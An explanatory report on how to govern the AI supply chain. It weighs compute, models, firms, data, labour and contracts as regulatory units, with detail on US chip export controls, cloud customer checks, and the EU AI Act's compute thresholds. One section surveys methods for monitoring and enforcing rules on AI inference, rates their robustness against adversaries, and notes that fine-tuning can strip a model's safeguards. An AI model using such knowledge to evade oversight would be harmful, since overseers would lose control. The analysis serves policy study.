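# Units of analysis for governing the AI supply chain: compute, data, models, labour, firms and contracts

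## The AI supply chain and what a rule's unit of analysis decides

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a unit of analysis is the kind of thing that a rule picks out and governs, such as a firm, a model, a data centre, a dataset or a contract. Lawmakers face a choice of units because no organisation builds an advanced AI system alone. Chip makers, cloud companies, publishers, labelling contractors, model developers and software firms supply one another, often across borders, and a law addressed to one of them can leave the rest free to carry on as before. The AI supply chain is the network of organisations, people and components that contribute to building and running AI systems. (The same words sometimes refer to the use of AI in ordinary logistics, which is a different subject.)

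Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree about which unit to govern, partly because they picture the supply chain differently. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, although legal definitions vary.

### One product, from chip to user

Grok Build is a programming tool that sends a programmer's request to an AI model, which returns code. It was called Cursor until 30 November 2026, when its new owner, SpaceX, renamed it (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Users can choose models from several companies, including OpenAI. The early steps in the supply chain for OpenAI's models are easiest to trace for ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) identifies ChatGPT's suppliers from public sources. Its facts date from 2020 to 2025,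 so some suppliers of the newest models may differ.

The route starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which prints patterns on silicon wafers. ASML sells this equipment to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips designed by NVIDIA, an American company that does no manufacturing itself. Muldoon and colleagues put TSMC's share of the AI chip market at about 90 per cent, and NVIDIA's share of top-end AI chips at 80 to 95 per cent. NVIDIA's customers also use its CUDA software, which gives their programs direct access to the chips and makes it harder to change supplier.

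Cloud providers buy the chips and rent out time on them. Microsoft built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI, which trained its GPT-4 model there. OpenAI receives computing capacity as a service, and Microsoft keeps the hardware.

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Repeating this across an enormous body of text takes data as well as chips. For GPT-3, an earlier model, OpenAI used about 570 gigabytes of text from a filtered scrape of the web, Wikipedia and two book collections of questionable origin, among other sources. Copyright holders have brought dozens of lawsuits over such material. OpenAI has also signed licences with publishers, including Axel Springer, Le Monde and the Financial Times, which give it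 permission to use their text as well as the text itself, whereas scraping provides only the text.

People then shape the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit it to a task such as answering questions or summarising medical visits. In one common form, people rank the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The people who label, write, rate or filter such material are called data workers, and they mostly work for contractors. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI has produced and labelled training data for OpenAI and done similar work for Microsoft, Google and Meta. Another contractor, Sama, paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label harmful content for OpenAI. Labels and rankings go to the developer, but Sama's workers may never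 deal with OpenAI.

Once OpenAI has a finished model, it sells access through an interface that other programs can call. Running a model after training is called inference. The programmer's request goes to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer. Engineers measure the work of training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model with N parameters, a rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × N × D, where D is the number of text fragments (tokens) used in training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference skips the correction, so each token takes only about 2 ×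 N FLOP, but every request uses more compute. In this example, total inference compute would overtake training compute after 30 trillion tokens of use.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which other firms can, within limits, download, run where they like, fine-tune and use in products they sell, without paying a fee. Firms that download an open-weight model like this have their own copies, which the developer has no practical way to recall.

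OpenAI had much more control under its custom contract with Cursor, which let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and OpenAI gave notice on 28 August. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed its decision in December. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement lets Grok Build keep access to OpenAI's GPT-6 models, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The programmer who receives the code at the end of the route had no part in either decision.

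### Rival meanings of "AI supply chain"

Few scholars would include all of those steps, and some would add others. Muldoon and colleagues found that Nathan and Widder (2022) used "AI supply chain" mainly for software production, while Brown (2023) discussed datasets, models and the vendors who sell them. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) focused on cloud systems, including "AI-as-a-service", the machine-learning tools that cloud companies rent out. An earlier paper by Muldoon and other co-authors focused on annotation work. Valdivia (2024) covered the widest range, from critical minerals through data centres and model development to electronic waste.

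Their own definition takes Valdivia's wide view. It covers the whole logistical process by which organisations turn raw materials into AI systems, up to the recycling or dumping of the hardware. They divide it into four connected spheres:

- AI infrastructure, which takes in mineral extraction, chips, the software that runs them, and data centres. NVIDIA reported that the tantalum, tin and gold in its products came from 259 companies.
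- AI preparation, which covers the production of datasets, the design and training of models, and data work.
- AI deployment, where individuals and businesses use the model directly or build products on top of it.
- E-waste, the discarded hardware, which by one estimate they cite could reach 5 million tonnes a year.

Foster traces part of the disagreement to different research traditions. Commodity-chain scholars look at extraction and the global division of labour. Value-chain researchers study which firms capture the money. Researchers with a more technical interest use the term "supply chain" and track how models, data and services combine into a finished application.

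A definition of the AI supply chain also reflects its author's purpose. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, write for organisations that use AI in settings such as healthcare and law, so they include every entity that contributes to a system's output. They base their approach on food labelling. A food manufacturer records its suppliers and batch numbers so that it can recall a product if an ingredient is contaminated. For a tool that summarises meetings, the ingredients would be the underlying model and its training data, the fine-tuning material, any documents the tool looks up, its standing instructions, and the surrounding software. Sheh and Geappen group the suppliers of such ingredients under data, models, programs and infrastructure. A hospital could use that list to find out why a summary contained an invented test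 result, but the list would not identify the mine that supplied the tantalum in the hardware.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope, covering only models and datasets and leaving computing to later work. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that individual people matter but take organisations as their unit, so a data worker appears on their map mainly through an employer.

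In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) warns that a very broad definition of the AI supply chain makes it hard to set priorities, while a very narrow one misses risks. She wants the US government to settle on a definition and to specify which components each of its AI initiatives covers. The second recommendation seems more useful, because even with an agreed definition, people would still have to choose which parts of the chain to examine. A government worried about a chip shortage needs to examine different parts from a hospital worried about false summaries.

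### A network with loops

Cen and colleagues model the AI supply chain as a graph, a set of points with links between them, rather than a line in which each company hands its product to the next. Their map, drawn from public records, contains 4,520 organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities, and the recipient is downstream. These positions are relative, so OpenAI is downstream of Microsoft when it rents computing from it and upstream when it supplies models for Microsoft's products.

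SpaceX, which owns Grok Build, has an even more complicated position. It also owns the Grok models and the Colossus computing centres, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* says that Anthropic's Claude models handle a large share of the tool's usage. That makes Anthropic a supplier to SpaceX. Anthropic is reportedly also a customer. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, relaying a report by the news site TechCrunch, puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for data-centre capacity at $1.25 billion a month. If so, each company is both upstream and downstream of the other.

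Loops can also form without any sale. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, admitted in court that his AI company xAI had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Hopkins and colleagues describe a slower loop, in which a company publishes articles written with a language model and the model's developer later scrapes them to train its successor. Investment can also form a loop. Cen and colleagues describe a company that invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first, and note that this circular financing may inflate market values.

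Parallel routes matter just as much to a regulator. When OpenAI announced it would cut Cursor off, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that programmers could still reach OpenAI's models inside the tool using their own access keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. In a network like this, closing one link stops everything below it only if there is no other route, so an authority has to check for one first. Where two companies supply each other, a law that places a duty on "the upstream provider" must also specify which supply the duty covers.

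### Four choices inside one rule

The phrases "regulating compute" and "regulating companies" can each describe quite different laws, because each can refer to any of four choices. The distinction between these choices set out below is a working one for comparing proposals, not an established one in the literature.

- The trigger is the fact that brings a rule into force, such as a level of training compute or of revenue.
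- The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must comply and can face a penalty.
- The thing monitored is whatever an inspector or auditor observes in order to check compliance.
- The intervention point is the place in the chain where an authority can require, block or change something.

Suppose a legislature fears that coding tools will help criminals break into computer systems, and passes a statute that applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company that trained the model must prevent customers from using it to write attack software. Inspectors check compliance by reading activity logs at the data centres that run the model. If the company fails to comply, the inspectors may order application firms to suspend their contracts for access to the model.

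| Choice | In the invented statute | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Model |
| Duty-holder | The company that trained the model | Firm |
| Thing monitored | Activity logs at the computing site | Data centre |
| Intervention point | Application firms' access agreements | Contract |

An advocate of compute governance could claim this statute as a success, since it counts operations and has inspectors visit data centres. So could someone who wants to regulate companies, since a company pays the fine. If the legislature replaced the compute figure with annual revenue and left the other three rows unchanged, the statute would cover a different set of companies, with the same duty and the same inspectors.

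Germany's supply-chain law of 2023 shows how much can depend on a rule's trigger, the fact that brings it into force. The law requires German companies with at least 1,000 employees to ensure that their suppliers meet minimum conditions, for instance on forced labour and freedom of association. The firm is both the trigger and the duty-holder, but what is monitored is how other firms treat their workers. Muldoon and colleagues welcome placing this duty on firms and question only the headcount threshold, because AI companies can have great influence with few employees. OpenAI, which they use for comparison, had only about 1,200 employees in 2024, and a developer with fewer than 1,000 would not be covered.

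### Accountability, monitoring and intervention

A unit passes the test of accountability if the law can identify a person or organisation that must answer for a breach, by explaining, correcting or paying for it, and that had enough control to prevent it. Shared production makes this difficult. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a healthcare app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the base model, a second fine-tunes it, and two hospitals supply the data. If the app drops an allergy from a patient's summary, any of the four may have contributed to the error. Fine-tuning blends their contributions, so nobody can simply trace the error to one of them by inspecting the finished model.

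Effective monitoring depends on whether outsiders can observe what they need to at a bearable cost, and whether those observations help them assess danger. Regulators often have to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk itself. Training compute is one such proxy, but even an accurate count of operations can be a poor guide to what a model will do if a criminal uses it.

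A place in the supply chain suits intervention to the extent that an authority can change what happens there and others cannot easily avoid it. The place is a chokepoint if very few parties hold it and the rest of the chain cannot easily go round them. ASML's position comes close to being one. OpenAI's contract with Cursor did not, at least for Cursor's users, because OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of the tool's user traffic, according to its chief executive, and other routes stayed open.

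A unit may do well on one test and badly on another. A government could slow chip production across the industry by stopping ASML's exports, but it could hardly hold ASML accountable for code a programmer writes with Grok Build, because ASML can neither observe the programmer nor control the model.

### The six candidate units

- Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services on which developers train and run models. Sastry and colleagues argued for governing it in 2024 because, as Muldoon and colleagues summarise the case, chips are easier to detect and count than other inputs and come from fewer suppliers.
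- Models are the unit when duties attach to a particular trained system, often once its training compute passes a set level. European Union legislators took this approach to general-purpose models in the AI Act, alongside controls on particular uses.
- Firms are the unit when a law governs a developer as a whole, including its security and internal research, whichever model is at issue. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this for frontier developers in 2025.
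- Data covers the datasets that go into a model, where they came from and who holds rights in them. Writers and news publishers press for control over it, largely through copyright suits, and Brackett wants one US framework to protect data throughout the chain.
- Labour includes data workers and also the engineers inside the laboratories. The African Content Moderators Union organises the former, and Muldoon and colleagues see leverage in the latter as well, since more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign in 2023 unless the board stepped down and reinstated the chief executive.
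- Contracts set the terms on which one organisation supplies another, and suppliers such as OpenAI already use them to govern their customers. Lawmakers could use them to carry duties and information past each firm's accountability horizon, the point beyond which it cannot see who supplies it or whom it supplies.

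## Compute: chips, data centres and cloud providers

Datasets, training code and finished models are files, and anyone who has one can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them at a port or refuse to let them leave. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Sastry, Heim and their 17 co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, disagreed about which policies would be desirable but agreed that an authority can get hold of compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI.

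Their argument depends on how much compute the largest models need. By their figures, that amount had doubled about every six months since 2010, until only a few organisations could afford to train such models. Critics dispute how closely a model's abilities follow its training compute. If abilities follow compute even roughly, an authority that controls large concentrations of chips has some control over who builds frontier models.

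### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues claim that compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one or more large buildings. Such a building can cover several football fields, draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and cost billions of dollars. Its owner also needs permits and a power connection, which leave records.

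Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time from whoever does. The holder can cut a user off through the network or by unplugging the chip. Two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time, unlike a published algorithm, which any number of people can use at once. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

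Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up each one's speed, memory and connections. The supply chain is also concentrated in ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA, and new suppliers are slow to appear because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

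| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, and they describe compute at industrial scale. Talent is rated in the middle because researchers are hard to compare (citation counts favour older ones) and because civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. A specialised model that needs little compute could still be dangerous, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and controls on large clusters would miss it. They still advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, because controlling it would intrude on a great many people.

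An authority could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing towards projects it favours, or to enforce rules. One of the more ambitious proposals is to require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips can carry it out.

### The chips behind a large training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, on chips that each complete about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs:

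10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

The assumed speed fits NVIDIA's H100. US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the H100 at 15,832 TPP. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit arithmetic, gives a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second. The example therefore assumes the chips run at about 40 per cent of their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another.

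Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, 32,000 H100s draw about 41 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. That was a conspicuous load when they wrote. They cited a newly announced Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s and an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

By September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The run in the example would use about a twentieth of that capacity. H100 servers using all of it at the same efficiency could finish the run in about four days. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so about 14,000 B200s could replace the 32,000 H100s and would fit in fewer than 200 racks.

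Satellites can still find a site like Colossus 2, but the training run inside it has become harder to identify. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that locating a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. To identify a particular run, an authority needs records from whoever sold, owns or rents out the chips.

### Export controls and chip location

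Export controls put the first duty on the seller. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for which destinations and users. A company that wants to ship a covered chip applies to BIS and identifies the buyer. BIS reviews the application either case by case or with a presumption of denial.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it relaxed its rules for some less advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters had to have an independent US laboratory confirm what the chips could do. They also had to give BIS a list of any intended remote users from China and seven other places, as Policy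 Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA has since stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China under licence.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, a supplier does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must then send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote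 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Once a chip leaves the country, BIS must rely heavily on what others declare about it. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US criminal investigation, shows how slowly the facts can emerge. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents visited the company with Singapore law enforcement. In November 2026, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere.

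The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would have chips supply some of this information. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, say it would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. A House committee approved a lighter version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not compel companies to fit tracking technology or a remote off-switch. Eastland describes a version that directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

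As of early December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The other, the Match Act, would further restrict what makers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML, can sell to China.

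NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and might be infeasible. NVIDIA has since announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement weakens the objection, but it is poor evidence of how well the software would work if an operator fed it false information.

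### Identity checks on cloud customers

A tracker could confirm that a chip was still in Indonesia without revealing that its user was in Shanghai. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted NVIDIA chips by renting 32 racks of servers in Indonesia, so no chip needed to enter China. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the deal was worth up to $100 million and that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

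Banks deal with a similar problem by checking who their customers are and who owns them. The November rule applies the same idea to computing. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The checks pass through several hands:

1. Before a sale, the chip seller asks the foreign data centre for evidence of its customer checks. These must establish whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.
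2. The data centre questions its customers and gives the seller the results. If it cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
3. The seller keeps the evidence to show BIS. It must apply for a licence if it knows that the data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.
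4. If the sale needs no licence, the seller warns the data centre that a later change of use may need one. The company that makes the change must then apply to BIS itself.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the computing between sites that work as a single pool. WilmerHale points out that an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips, so the duty applies to the organisation best placed to know who is using them.

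National Law Review converts the limit to 758 H100s, or five racks of 72 B200s. At the speed in the training example, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies to clusters far smaller than frontier training requires. INF Tech's 32 racks would be nearly seven times the limit. However, the text of the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips.

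The rule is in force, but its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service, not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

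BIS also maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence when a covered company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies in breach to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, because many companies in China and South-East Asia had thought such rentals were legal.

NVIDIA staff have verbally told cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The instruction applies only to new deals.

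### Cloud providers as record-keepers and enforcers

Cloud providers could also record how much computing each customer uses. In an earlier paper, Heim and other co-authors proposed that cloud providers act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A provider would protect the systems it hosts, log their use, check customers' claims against the logs and withdraw service from any who broke the rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends this scheme from training to inference.

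Suppose the developer in the training example rents its 32,000 H100s from one company. The provider's billing records show the customer's name, the number of chips and the 90-day rental period. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time gives a ceiling of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and data on how heavily the chips were used lowers the estimate towards 10²⁶. The provider could report this figure to a regulator without opening the customer's files. If the developer had declared a run a tenth of that size, the regulator would have grounds to question the declaration and could order the provider to suspend the account.

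This method fails if the developer splits the run between two providers and nobody combines their records. It is also weaker when a company trains models in its own data centres, as SpaceX can with Colossus, because the developer and the record-keeper are the same company.

In the United States, a general duty on cloud providers to report large training runs remains a proposal. A 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government later revoked it. The November rule is narrower, since its duties depend on who the customer is and where the data centre is. Some host countries are also starting to ask for records. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

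### Smuggling, foreign rental, substitutes and privacy

Chips are easy to count in a warehouse, but smugglers have moved them in large quantities. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* describes another case, in which a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 banned NVIDIA chips as security for a $14 million loan and put the rack's serial number on the application. Bloomberg found this record in the bank's paperwork, but only after the rack had reached China.

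No outsider can say with confidence how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on how much compute China's models need. Both put the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, but ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to observe. Compute is therefore much easier to measure in one data centre than across a country.

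Defenders of export controls can point to higher prices in China. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips sold there for $2.8 million, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. At more than four times the normal price, buyers get less computing for their money. That may be enough if the aim is to slow a rival's industry, but it does little to prevent a single dangerous model, because a determined buyer may need only a few hundred racks.

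The US Senate has passed a bill that would make chip smuggling riskier by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* also cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

Foreign rental is harder to condemn than smuggling because much of it took place openly and was understood to be lawful. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in South-East Asia, about three times as many as in the training example. Renters can also move to other countries. After the White House said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe. The November rule applies worldwide because renters can move in this way, and it would be much weaker if it covered only the countries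 where rental is now common.

Chinese buyers can also turn to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports expected 2026 output of 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu together, and 300,000 from Cambricon. Total supply may reach 3.5 million, including about 1 million made abroad, against demand well above 5 million. These counts mix chips of different quality, but they suggest that American controls still limit supply, and they show a large market for any Chinese company that can meet the remaining demand. One risk of compute governance that Sastry and colleagues listed is that controls give the excluded country a reason to build a supply chain the controls cannot reach. The November rule is meant to slow this process by requiring licences when foreign factories make advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised.

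How much privacy customers lose depends on what a provider has to record. Checking who owns a company that rents hundreds of chips reveals little about any individual. Monitoring the work on those chips could expose trade secrets, and logging questions to a chatbot could expose a user's illness or political views. Sastry and colleagues recommend privacy-preserving techniques and legal safeguards for every control. Ansari warns that the privacy problem is worse for inference, where monitoring may mean inspecting individual requests.

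### Governing inference compute

Even in 2024, most AI computing was used to run models, which is known as inference. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work according to NVIDIA, and 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business. A company needs thousands of chips to serve millions of users, but may need only a few dozen to run a single copy of a model. The argument that compute is large and conspicuous is therefore weaker once training has finished.

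Developers can also get more from a model by using more compute at inference, such as by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that this might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The laws and codes in his survey contain no duties tied to inference.

He identifies 20 ways to govern inference and rates how ready each one is. Fifteen receive the top rating, "currently deployable":

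| Purpose | Deployable now | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: gather evidence of use | Counts of the text each request consumes; separate counts for hidden reasoning; region of service; customer identity and request logs | Logs of which parts of a model a request activates; energy use per request |
| Verification: check that the evidence is true | Signed records of an AI agent's actions; reports of capability tests; logs of sources; visible reasoning | Proof that a model ran inside secure hardware; hardware certificates for each output; cryptographic proofs of the computation |
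| Enforcement: limit what a system does | Access licences; output filters; geographical limits; caps on use; permissions for agents; restrictions on tools; off-switches | None |

The top rating means only that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. Companies built many of these features for billing or security. Ansari relied mainly on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and assigned the ratings himself. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

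Ansari also tested each method against 12 kinds of opponent, combining three levels of skill with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who modifies the model. Signed records of agents' actions did best, but he judged them adequate against only five of the 12. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, though a provider can close the account of a customer who does this on its servers.

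Ansari therefore considers supervision workable for cooperative providers whose users have low or moderate skill. A regulator could soon require such providers to identify their customers, measure their use and suspend accounts. It would find it much harder to verify a hostile provider's logs.

The November rule, which BIS issued two months after Ansari's paper, is simpler. It limits how much computing power a data centre may offer covered companies without a licence, whether they use it to train models or run them. The only exception by type of use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the supplier must report these to BIS. A regulator can apply a capacity limit without reading anyone's requests, but the limit applies equally to a medical chatbot and a tool for writing malware. It also does not cover someone who downloads an open-weight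 model and runs it on a few chips of their own.

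## Models: training thresholds, and the rival proposal to regulate uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attached duties to trained models instead of to the computing used to train them, and California's legislature tried to do the same that year. Opponents of this approach want the law to address what people do with AI, whichever model they use.

### The case for regulating models

A model gains its abilities in training. A model that can find security flaws in software has that ability before any customer uses it, and anyone who copies the weights gets the ability too. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that some of a frontier model's abilities are hard to predict before development and may stay unknown for a time afterwards. A developer or a government can look for them before release, when it is still possible to hold the model back.

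One model may also underlie thousands of products. If its developer fixes a flaw before release, all of those products benefit. Otherwise each company that builds on the model has to find the flaw itself, usually with less expertise and less access to the model than the developer has.

Training compute can give a regulator even earlier notice, because developers plan a large run before they start it. The same paper counts this as an advantage of compute thresholds, along with how easy compute is to measure and verify. Their main weakness, according to the paper, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

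### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a precise test for the lower tier, which the Act itself lacks.

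| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | More than 10²³ FLOP of training, and able to generate text, speech, or images or video from text | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training |
| Main duties | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | All of these, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

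The lower test is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets it, but stays outside the rules if it can do nothing else. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but they set out how the Commission will interpret it when enforcing it.

At the upper tier, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, so notification can be due before training begins. The Act uses "provider" for the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

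A provider may contest the presumption, for example with test results showing that its model is much less capable than the leading models. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Safeguards do not rebut the presumption. If a model could help someone design a weapon but refuses to do so, the Commission would treat the refusal as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the size or quality of the training data.

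The EU rules are therefore only partly "model-based". A property of the model usually triggers the duties, but they fall on a company. The intervention point is the EU market, from which the Commission can order a provider to recall a model. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the model rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

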